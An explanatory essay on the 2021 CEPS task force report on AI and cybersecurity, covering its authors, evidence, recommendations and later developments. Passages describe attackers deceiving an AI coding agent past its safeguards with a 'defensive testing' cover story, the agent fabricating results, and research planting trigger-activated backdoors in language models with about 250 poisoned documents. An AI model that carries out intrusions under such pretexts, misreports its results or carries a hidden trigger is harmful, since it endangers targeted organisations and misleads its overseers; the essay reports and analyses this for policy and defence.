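# The CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity and its 2021 report

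## Who wrote the report, and what they set out to do

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against attack. Defenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot intruders, attackers use it to get in, and AI systems can themselves be targets for people who want to deceive, break or steal them. In autumn 2019 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels, convened a task force of companies, public bodies, academics and civil society groups. CEPS published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), in May 2021. It surveys these uses and dangers of AI and makes 17 recommendations to EU institutions, member states, companies and researchers.

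### CEPS and its task forces

CEPS's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists 62 researchers, 189 members and 135 publications for that year. The World Economic Forum's page *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)* lists more than 100 corporate members, including central banks, diplomatic missions and international business organisations. CEPS also works for the EU institutions it writes about. In December 2021, for example, it contributed to a study of cybersecurity rules for digital products, meant to help the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws) choose between policy options. CEPS reports that the study found a single law covering all products to be the most cost-effective option. CEPS describes itself as independent, but it is also close to the firms that EU rules would bind and to the officials who draft them.

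A CEPS task force is a temporary working group in which outsiders with a stake in a question meet over some months and a few rapporteurs write up the result. For another such group, *Shaping Union in Europe's Capital Markets*, CEPS and the European Capital Markets Institute (ECMI) invited market participants, policymakers and academics. ECMI's rules for one task force state explicitly that neither members nor their companies necessarily endorse the final report. In 2018, Lorenzo Pupillo and Afonso Ferreira, two of the later rapporteurs on AI and cybersecurity, co-wrote a CEPS task force report on a related subject, how researchers should disclose software flaws.

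The AI group's web page (CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*) and the preface to the final report list no fee or sponsor, so it is unclear who funded the group or whether the companies paid to take part.

### Four meetings, then a long stretch online

The group met in person four times in under five months. On 10 September 2019 it reviewed the current situation, with presentations from companies and the Commission. The 29 October meeting covered AI as a defensive tool, and the 5 December meeting covered the protection of AI systems. On 22 January 2020 the members presented their first output, an evaluation of an EU checklist, to Commission officials. After the pandemic began, the group continued its work remotely until March 2021.

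Pupillo and colleagues count 34 Task Force members: 17 private organisations, eight EU institutions, one international body, one multilateral body, two civil society groups, and five universities or think tanks. The member list in the annex differs slightly, with 18 names under companies and 11 under public bodies. Four of the companies (F-Secure, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Vectra) sell security products. Microsoft, Huawei and SAP sell technology more broadly, and banks, insurers and consultancies make up much of the rest.

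Public bodies were also present, but the annex lists the representatives of ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the European Central Bank and NATO as observers, and the official from the Council of the EU attended in her own capacity. ENISA's observer status matters because the fifth recommendation would put ENISA in charge of coordinating security certification for AI.

Pupillo, who heads CEPS's cybersecurity work, coordinated the group. His fellow rapporteurs were Stefano Fantin, a legal researcher at KU Leuven; Ferreira, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS; and Carolina Polito, a research assistant at CEPS. The advisory board had four members: Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Marc Stoecklin of IBM's research centre in Zurich. The board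 members, along with companies and invited speakers, wrote or supplied large parts of the text.

| Contributor | Material in the report |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's team | The section on technical standards for AI |
| F-Secure | The section on AI in cars, robots and other physical systems |
| McAfee | Why companies adopt AI for defence |
| Palo Alto Networks | Detecting malware, and the work that still falls to human analysts |
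| Vectra | Practical benefits of machine learning in detecting and answering intrusions |
| Stoecklin (IBM) | The traits of attacks that use AI |
| Taddeo | The ethics of AI in defence, and the argument over trust |
| Bryson | The security risks of treating AI as if it were human |
| Rickli | Deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video, sound or text), and the unequal positions of different actors |
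| David Clark (MIT) | The insecurity of the networks on which AI depends |
| Martin Dion (Kudelski, a security company) | A model of the threats to AI systems, and, with Bryson, secure development |

### What kind of evidence this is

The task force reviewed existing literature and drew on contributions from its members and speakers, but ran no experiments. Readers can usually tell from the footnotes which of these sources a claim rests on. The footnotes are worth reading because the quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

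Pupillo and colleagues put "dwell time", the period between an intruder's entry into a network and the intruder's removal, at about 177 days in Europe in December 2019. They then state that AI techniques have "dramatically reduced" it, but give no figure for the reduced time. In a footnote, they cite a talk at a CEPS event by Matt Walmsley, who represented Vectra on the task force. Vectra sells AI systems that detect intruders. The claim may be true, but a vendor's talk without a figure for the reduced time cannot establish it.

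The same goes for a boxed example on hidden tunnels, which intruders use to smuggle stolen data out of a network inside ordinary-looking traffic. According to the box, a neural network will detect the tunnel from the intruder's departures from normal behaviour, however the intruder tries to disguise it. The source is a post on Vectra's blog. The example next to it, on criminals who divert internet traffic by falsely announcing other people's addresses, is much better supported. Researchers at MIT and the University of California at San Diego trained a model on five years of routing data, and Pupillo and colleagues report both the telltale patterns and the problem of false alarms.

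The report also combines material from different contributors without reconciling it. In the pages from McAfee, the worldwide shortage of cybersecurity experts is about one and a half million, but a few pages later it is four million. Both figures come from industry workforce studies, the first from 2017 and the second from 2019, and the report uses both to argue that there are too few people and machines must fill the gap.

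F-Secure's section is among the most cautious in the report, and the chapters on attacks against AI cite published experiments, so it would be unfair to dismiss the whole report as vendors' marketing. A less obvious weakness is that it relies heavily on a few works. One 2019 article by Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi is the source of the framework for AI's defensive uses, the case for preferring "reliable" to "trustworthy" AI, and the three practices meant to make AI reliable. A 2019 paper by Marcus Comiter of Harvard's Belfer Center, an invited speaker, is the source of most of the classification of attacks on AI and the idea of testing an AI system's suitability before adopting it. On these points the "extensive review" of literature relies on one author or one team, so agreement between chapters is weaker support than it looks.

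The report gives few details of disagreement within the group. Footnotes to four of the proposed measures, all on the protection of AI systems, record that "some Task Force participants" had concerns about feasibility, cost or intrusiveness, but do not identify those participants.

### The first output: marking the EU's checklist

Sixteen months before its final report, the task force tried out its approach on a document from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed. The group, which had more than 50 members, issued ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019, along with a pilot checklist of 131 items for designers and developers. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a later revision of the checklist, gives the guidelines' seven headings as human oversight, technical robustness, privacy,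 transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. A typical item in the revised list is whether independent third parties can audit the system.

Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin wrote up the group's assessment as CEPS's *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List* (2020). They put these questions to the checklist:

- Do its items refer to existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR), and if so how?
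- Do they refer to moral principles that are not law?
- Do they allow for attacks on AI being fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks?
- Do they suit systems with different levels of risk?
- Are they flexible enough, with clear and easy measurement, for developers and small firms to carry out?
- Would they create obstacles for industry?

The third question, whether a checklist recognises that attacks on AI are fundamentally different, assumes that they are, and the 2021 report later argues this. The last three questions are about proportionality and burden, and some members later objected to their own group's recommendations on the same grounds.

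The evaluation commented on the items and suggested changes. It judged the public consultation a success overall, with more than 450 stakeholders signed up, and acknowledged that the expert group had the hard job of producing a simple checklist for a complex subject. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation and one of the two civil society members, says the aim was to add items that would strengthen the protection of human rights. The organisation, which took part in the work, also says that Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, gave "extremely positive feedback" when the group presented it to her.

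The task force's effect on the checklist is harder to trace. The pilot had closed on 1 December 2019, seven weeks before the presentation, but the expert group was still revising the checklist, and the final version came out in July 2020. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) links the changes to a pilot with over 350 stakeholders, and the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* likewise credits the feedback in general. The task force may have had some influence or none. By 2021, its disagreement with the expert group had shifted from individual items to the word "trustworthy".

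### Machine learning, by way of odd and even numbers

Most of the AI at issue is machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Pupillo and colleagues explain the difference with the simple task of sorting odd numbers from even ones. A programmer can write the rule directly: if X divided by two is an integer, display "even", otherwise display "odd". This is symbolic AI, which they say has the knowledge of a seven-year-old.

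The machine learning version has no such rule. It starts as a network of nodes joined by links, each with a number called its weight. The programmer supplies a training dataset, here a set of numbers categorized as odd or even. During training, an algorithm computes the weights from these examples until the output is good enough, for example until the program sorts 97% of test numbers correctly. The weights then stay fixed, and the network with its weights is the model that sorts new numbers.

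The example shows what matters for security, though in practice nobody would train a network to do a task that one line of code does perfectly. The trained program is usually but not always right, and what it has learned is stored in a large number of weights that can't be read as a rule. Whoever chooses the training examples also influences the result. If the programmer lets training continue after the system goes into use, the weights keep changing with whatever data come in. Pupillo and colleagues call such a system "evolving" and one with fixed weights "static".

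In supervised learning, an algorithm trains on examples that already contain the right answer. In unsupervised learning it groups data without any answers, and in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error from rewards. Deep learning uses large neural networks with many layers, each passing its results to the next. The systems under discussion in 2021 mostly sorted things into categories, such as malicious or harmless, stop sign or green light. The report mentions GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a source of convincing fake text.

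### Two halves and 17 recommendations

After an introduction, the report has one part on AI in cybersecurity, one on cybersecurity for AI, and one on policy. Recommendations 1 to 11 come under "AI for cybersecurity", the use of AI to protect computer systems. They range from sharing data on threats to export controls, the shortage of skilled staff and limits on publishing AI research. Recommendations 12 to 17 come under "cybersecurity for AI", the protection of AI systems themselves. They cover testing before adoption, detection of attacks, secure development, record-keeping, audits and plans for when an attack succeeds.

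The division is useful but not strict. The task force recommends that public buyers enforce security requirements for AI systems (recommendation 2) and that AI undergo security certification (recommendation 5). Both recommendations are about protecting AI from attack, but they appear in the first list. A reader who wants to know what the task force would ask of an AI developer therefore has to read both lists.

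The task force did most of its work when the Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, was the main statement of EU plans. It finished in March 2021. On 21 April the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation with special duties for "high-risk" systems, and on 28 May Pupillo and colleagues published their report. They had time to welcome the proposal, say that it could be clearer about the steps needed to secure AI, and offer their recommendations as more concrete guidance, but not to rework the whole report around it. The last chapter introduces the proposed regulation but still cites the White Paper on what makes an application high-risk and which requirements follow.

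## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and how open AI research should be

Pupillo and colleagues sort the defensive uses of AI into a "3R model": robustness, resilience and response.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working in its original configuration despite bad inputs or other disturbances. AI can help by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. Amazon's CodeGuru, which went on general release in June 2020, reviews programmers' source code for bugs. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack by adapting while continuing to function. AI's main use here is detection. Older security products compare files with a list of known malware, but some 592,000 new malicious files appear each day, too many for any list to cover. AI tools instead learn what normal activity looks like on a network and flag departures from it. Response is what a system does by itself once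 an attack is under way. One example is the adaptive honeypot, a decoy computer that changes its behaviour as an intruder explores it and records the intruder's methods.

The categories are looser than these definitions suggest. Pupillo and colleagues put anomaly detection under both robustness and resilience. Their "response" category ranges from isolating an infected machine to choosing which of an opponent's vulnerabilities to attack. A tool that can choose what to attack is a weapon, even when a defender owns it.

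### The best defensive example, and its false alarms

The report's strongest case for AI in defence concerns the routing of internet traffic. The internet consists of about 70,000 separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it holds. The protocol has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true, so a dishonest operator can announce a block that belongs to MIT, for example, and receive traffic meant for MIT. Hijackers have used this method to send spam and steal bitcoin.

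Testart, Richter and colleagues, in *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* (2019), went looking for networks that do this again and again. From five years of emails on a network operators' mailing list they extracted 23 networks that operators had repeatedly reported for hijacking. They then compared the routing behaviour of these 23 with that of legitimate networks, using a snapshot of the global routing table for every five minutes from 2014 to 2018. Pupillo and colleagues pick out three telltale traits:

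- Hijackers' announcements come and go. They last about 50 days on average, against two years for legitimate networks.
- Hijackers announce many more blocks of addresses.
- Their blocks are often registered in several countries or continents, while most networks hold no foreign addresses.

A machine learning model trained on features like these flagged about 900 more networks. Pupillo and colleagues write that the model could "identify malicious actors", though they mention false positives from short-term announcements, human error and rerouting done to block an attack. Testart and colleagues claim less, reporting that they found signs of malice among the 900, but also networks with configuration mistakes and some benign hijacking.

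A repeat of the study shows how hard it is to remove the false alarms. Jaw, Müller and colleagues (2024) used one snapshot a day in *Serial BGP Hijackers*, about 50 times less data, and found that the original observations largely held. When they reran the original model on the test sample, 88% of the networks it flagged were hijackers, and it caught 99% of the hijackers. With their own version, 97% of the flagged networks were hijackers, but it caught only 75% of the hijackers. Applied to 10,622 networks for 2019 to 2023, their version flagged 766, including 279 that the first study had also flagged.

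These percentages are based on 23 known hijackers and 217 legitimate networks. Hijackers are probably rarer than that on the internet as a whole, so a larger share of the 766 flags is probably false. A flag gives an operator good reason to investigate a network, but not to cut it off. Better detection also doesn't fix the underlying weakness. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding the State of Internet Routing Security*, Testart and Clark (2020) say it persists mainly for economic reasons, including the disadvantage of moving first, and not for lack of technical proposals.

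### What attackers gain

On the attackers' side, Pupillo and colleagues follow a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others in arguing that AI expands existing threats, introduces new ones and changes the character of threats.

Existing threats expand because cheap computing and freely available code allow more people to attack and experienced attackers to do more. Software can produce thousands of fraudulent messages tailored to individual recipients, each of which used to take a person some time to write. Attacks can also become harder to spot. IBM researchers demonstrated this with DeepLocker, malware that hides inside an ordinary application, such as a video-conferencing program, and stays dormant until it recognises its target by face, voice or location.

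The main new threat in the report is the deepfake. In March 2019 criminals used AI software to imitate the voice of a German parent company's chief executive and persuaded the head of a subsidiary to transfer €220,000. The character of threats also changes because attackers can target AI systems themselves, through their training data and inputs.

This was weak evidence about 2021. DeepLocker was a laboratory demonstration, and the voice fraud was a single case that a good human mimic might have managed. For some time, people had expected more AI attacks than occurred. In a survey at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

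The task force's first recommendation is that policymakers, technical experts and companies work together to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI, learning from cybersecurity regulation and bioethics. This is hard to disagree with, but checking whether it has been carried out would be difficult because it names no body to do the work and sets no deadline.

### The rival views of the balance

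The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in 2018 that AI could help defenders more than attackers. He reasoned that attacks use the strengths of computers and people against the weaknesses of both, and that defence has suffered because so much of it depends on people. This disadvantage should shrink as computers take over work that only humans could do.

In their 2019 article, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued that AI gives defenders a tactical advantage but creates strategic danger. If AI finds and repairs flaws early, "zero-days", flaws for which no repair yet exists, do less damage and sell for less on the black market. But a system that strikes back automatically may hit harder than its owners intended, the other side may retaliate, and the exchange could escalate into physical conflict.

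In 2016, Rebecca Slayton rejected the assumption behind much of this debate, that attackers dominate cyberspace. She found no empirical evidence for it and argued that the balance between attack and defense depends on the costs and benefits of each operation. She also argued that believing attack is generally superior is harmful because it makes states more willing to strike.

Pupillo and colleagues concluded that reliable evidence was lacking, and that nobody could say whether machine learning that finds software flaws would help the people who exploit those flaws more than the people who fix them. They were not consistent, however. Elsewhere in the report they expected AI to narrow the attackers' advantage, and in an April 2021 commentary they wrote that AI was making any form of defence "an uphill battle". The evidence at the time supported only the first of these positions.

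### What 2025 and 2026 added

Two contests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, show how far automated defence has come. In the 2016 final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems patched their own flaws and exploited their opponents' without human help, but on small programs written for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws, and it rewarded finding and repairing them. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. This is what Schneier hoped for, but attackers need only find flaws, and even in a contest designed for defenders the systems patched fewer than they found.

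Attackers' use of AI advanced comparably. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the operators told the model it was doing defensive security testing, and that it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated and invented results, so the operators had to check them by hand. The account comes from Anthropic itself, though it does not show the company in a favourable light.

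The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a February assessment by more than 100 experts, described malicious groups as using AI tools to "assist" in cyber operations. It also said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later tests make both descriptions look dated. In March Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on it. In July British and American government testers used a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. The strongest models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. That is a lower standard than "reliably", but the lower standard explains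 little of the difference between half an hour and 20 hours.

These results measure ability under test conditions. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and real-world attacks seen so far have mostly used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September.

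Martin's article also sets out the best current argument that attackers still have the advantage, which comes from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while defence often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defence down. The NCSC is building an AI defence system for government networks and essential services, but Chismon says that organisations can't yet rely on AI for defence.

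This is a serious problem for Schneier's argument. He hoped AI would remove the human bottleneck in defence, and it can now do much of the technical work. But the bottleneck is partly about who takes responsibility, which better models alone don't solve. Galina Antova, head of the security start-up Kai, is more hopeful. In *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026), she says that attackers have the upper hand for now but that defenders could gain a permanent advantage within 12 to 18 months. She sells autonomous defence, which is a reason to give her forecast less weight.

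A better reason to think that defenders could win in the long run is that programmers can write a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a piece of code has a given security property. Such proofs have traditionally taken years of expert labour. The one for the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. AI that can write both code and proofs could greatly reduce the work. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to search for bugs, but once a security property has been proved, the attacker's model has no bugs to find that would violate it.

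A proof covers only the property it states, which may be well short of showing that a whole product is secure. A proof about code also doesn't help when an intruder logs in with a stolen password. Over the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies got into outside systems during security tests, and most of the models did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Slayton's position has held up best. Attacking a neglected network has become very easy, while attacking verified code may become nearly impossible, and a single verdict on "the balance" would hide this difference. Taddeo and her co-authors were probably right that early repair brings a tactical gain. Their fear that automatic counterattacks would escalate remains untested, because the systems now being built mainly find and fix weaknesses and do not hit back.

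### What would settle it

Counting patches or attacks won't settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A record number of patches could mean that software is getting safer or that there is more to fix than anyone thought, and attack counts leave out the best attacks because those go unnoticed.

A better measure would track a large sample of individual flaws, recording when someone first found each one, when a patch came out, when most affected organisations had installed it, and when attackers first used the flaw. If AI favours defence, the share of flaws that attackers exploit before the patch is in place should fall. The gap between a patch's release and its installation is especially important because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may already be that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can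 fix them.

Researchers would also need to know how much each successful intrusion costs both sides, and to inspect networks at random to estimate how many intrusions go undetected. Without these figures, it seems reasonable to conclude as of late 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely, defenders may have better long-term prospects, and the net effect on damage is unknown.

### People

Automation hasn't removed the need for staff. The task force's eleventh recommendation is to address the shortage and uneven distribution of skilled people, partly by offering AI careers in the public sector, which loses talent to large technology companies. As an example of AI reducing the skill needed to start security work, the report cites Texas A&M University, where student workers use an AI tool to decide which alerts to pass on. The example comes from a case study by Vectra, which sells the tool.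 Taddeo, however, warns that analysts who leave detection to machines may lose the skill, and says they should keep practising it, as pilots keep landing aircraft by hand. Chismon's argument strengthens her case, because a person who must answer for a machine's decision has to be able to judge it.

### Should researchers publish everything?

If the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, it matters who gets it first. The report's sixth recommendation calls for "appropriate limitations" on the full openness of research output such as algorithms and model parameters (a trained model's weights). These limitations are meant to leave time to assess the security risks before anyone can use the work.

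Brundage and his co-authors proposed a system for AI research similar to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer privately and delays publication until a patch is ready. AI researchers would assess the risk of a result before publishing it, and a coordinating institution could hold back dangerous work until safeguards existed. The researchers would still get credit for being first.

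Pupillo and colleagues call for "extreme caution" in restricting openness in AI research, because openness lets others reproduce results, find faults in software and expose biases in data that the original team missed, and it helps different systems work together. Their case for restriction is muddled in places, though. For example, they warn that attackers could steal poorly protected open-source models, but these models are already public.

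They also report two objections that are more fundamental. The first is that delay works differently for AI. When ordinary software has a flaw the public doesn't know about, the manufacturer knows how to fix it, so the delay can end once the fix is ready. Flaws in AI systems are often widely known, but nobody knows how to fix them. Delay could then last indefinitely and leave defenders without information that attackers may already have. The second objection, from a RAND Corporation researcher, is that AI techniques are already so widely known that only their intended use is worth hiding.

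The first objection is strong against secrecy about AI's own weaknesses, but much weaker against holding back a model that finds flaws in ordinary software, because those flaws can be fixed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If software makers get such a model before the public does, they can patch the flaws first, and the delay ends when the patches are in place. This applies coordinated disclosure to a whole model and is the best argument for recommendation 6, although the task force did not have it in 2021.

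AI companies also put safeguards meant to block harmful requests on the models they sell. In the 2025 espionage campaign, attackers used a plausible lie to get past them.

### Export controls and downloadable models

Governments can also restrict who receives a technology abroad. Pupillo and colleagues doubted that this would work well for AI. Software is hard to stop at a border, and European firms had sold surveillance tools to authoritarian governments despite the rules. Controls on "intrusion software" had also covered legitimate tools for testing security and reporting flaws. China had not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on such exports, so under strict European rules, European firms might simply lose business to competitors.

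In Recommendation 9, the task force calls for an evaluation of how export rules affect AI in cybersecurity, clear rules that hamper neither trade nor openness, and an EU mechanism to govern the transfer of technology between civilian and military uses. In Recommendation 10, it calls for closer civilian and military cooperation, for example through a shared security design for AI applications. Tightening controls is hard to reconcile with moving technology more freely, and the task force leaves that problem to others.

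The report treats the EU's 2009 export-control regulation as current law, but the EU adopted a replacement, Regulation 2021/821, on 20 May 2021, eight days before the report was published. The new law lets authorities require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on the control list if the buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. This addresses the complaint about surveillance exports but does much less about general-purpose AI, because the provision covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, and the EU's control list exempts software already in the public domain.

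The United States provided a sharper test of export controls in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The law firm Mayer Brown, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, records that the department also authorised release to specific trusted partners. Export controls can evidently restrict access to a model that runs on its maker's computers, although in this case Americans lost access too.

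They can't do the same for a model that people download and run themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with the full weights due for release later that month. The government testers compared it with the leading closed models, which they ran with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
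| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 is well behind a few closed models, but it completed one attack, so they are no longer the only models with this ability. Its built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and no government can recall the model once people have copied it.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend downloadable models as one hedge for countries without a leading AI developer of their own, because a foreign government can't switch them off. The task force treated openness mainly as something to weigh against security. After June 2026, a European hospital or power company also has a security reason to want open models, even though its attackers can download the same ones. That favours limiting releases case by case, based on how much a new model adds to what attackers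 can already download, over a general presumption against release.

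## How AI systems are attacked, and why the report prefers reliability to trust

AI systems are software running on hardware, so attackers can get into them through ordinary programming mistakes. Machine learning also exposes them to attacks that don't depend on mistakes in the code. Pupillo and colleagues define an attack on an AI system as deliberately manipulating it to make it malfunction, and point out that the attacker may not need to break into a computer.

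One example comes from French security experts, who imagined how someone might abuse a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Before a big match, an opponent leaves his phone next to a star footballer's and then declares himself ill. The app sends the footballer a warning, and he has to quarantine. The opponent does this without hacking anything, and the app works exactly as its programmers intended.

That app follows fixed rules. With machine learning, an attacker can also tamper with the training data or, if the system keeps learning in use, with what it learns. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day of its launch. The attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can act on a system) therefore includes datasets, road signs and members of the public. Pupillo and colleagues apply the idea too broadly when they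 add a "smart ambulance" with punctured tyres, since these would stop any ambulance.

A software patch replaces faulty code, so it doesn't help when the fault lies in what a model has learned. Pupillo and colleagues explain this clearly, but later write that AI systems can "ideally be patched like any other IT system". The closest equivalent to a patch is to retrain the model on clean data or go back to an earlier version. The developer has to know which data were bad and when they came in to do this.

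### The main kinds of attack

In an input attack, the attacker changes what the system is shown while the system itself works normally. According to Marcus Comiter, five centimetres of white tape on a stop sign could make a model classify it as a green light. Other researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes push it furthest towards a wrong answer. Without a copy, they can send the system many queries or develop the attack on a substitute model, because an altered image that fools one model often fools another.

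Real attackers usually use simpler methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

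Some input attacks use false reports and don't require altering anything. A man pulled 99 phones down a street in a wagon at walking pace, and Google Maps registered a traffic jam. David Clark of MIT uses this case to argue that encryption wouldn't protect self-driving cars that exchange traffic data, because "encrypted lies are still lies". Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't make it true.

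Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training data so that the finished model is flawed. The flaw may be general, or it may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might recognise every road sign correctly except a "no entry" sign with a particular mark on it.

Attackers can also steal a model. One method is to measure how much power a chip uses while it runs the model. The attacker takes a part of a secret weight small enough to have only 16 possible values, calculates the power use that each value would cause, and sees which one matches the measurements. A stolen copy is valuable in itself and makes input attacks easier to design.

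### The drug-dose figure

As an example of data poisoning, Pupillo and colleagues write that adding 8% of erroneous data to an AI system for drug dosage could change the dose by 75.06% for half of the patients using it.

The number is correct, but it describes doses that models predicted, and no patient took them. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) used a public dataset of 5,700 people to predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The models were linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of facts about each case.

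The term "erroneous data" is also misleading, because it suggests ordinary mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues designed each false record to do as much damage as possible. Their program adjusted a record, retrained the model, checked whether the error had grown, and repeated these steps until the error stopped growing. In one type of model, making 20% of the training data false changed the dose by about 139% for half of the patients.

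Pupillo and colleagues also leave out the second half of the paper, which presents a defence called TRIM. TRIM fits a model, sets aside the records furthest from the model's predictions, refits on the rest, and repeats. In most experiments, the average squared error with TRIM stayed within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger tested another defence on 26 datasets in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) and found it effective against the attacks they considered. The 75% figure therefore describes an undefended model facing a well-informed attacker.

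### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Later work on language models is more worrying. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

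Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the models write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

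For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour. They used a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and its success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data.

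This is strong evidence that planting a backdoor can take little effort, but weaker evidence that an outsider could control a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

The attackers in the two poisoning studies had different goals, so the studies can't be compared by percentage alone. The warfarin attack made predictions less accurate overall, which routine accuracy checks would probably reveal. A backdoored language model passes such checks because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

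### Taddeo's argument against trust

Hidden flaws of this kind are central to Mariarosaria Taddeo's case against "trustworthy AI", which she set out in a section of the report. Her argument goes like this:

1. To trust a system is to hand over a task without controlling how the system does it.
2. Trust is justified only if we can assess the system's trustworthiness, meaning how likely it is to behave as expected and how much we stand to lose if it doesn't.
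3. For a system that people may attack, this depends on robustness, its ability to keep behaving as expected after someone has tampered with its inputs or its model.
4. To assess robustness, we would have to test every possible alteration, and there are far too many.
5. A good record doesn't fill the gap, because the system may already contain a dormant attack.
6. We therefore can't assess trustworthiness, and trust is unwarranted.

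Taddeo still wants organisations to give tasks to AI, but to keep control over it, including the power to stop it. She calls this reliability, so the fourth recommendation is that standards and certification should support "the reliability of AI, rather than its trustworthiness".

F-Secure's section of the report strengthens step 4 for evolving systems. Such a system learns from each input, so its response can depend on the inputs that came before. A tester must therefore consider the order of the inputs as well as the inputs themselves. Ten different inputs can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion.

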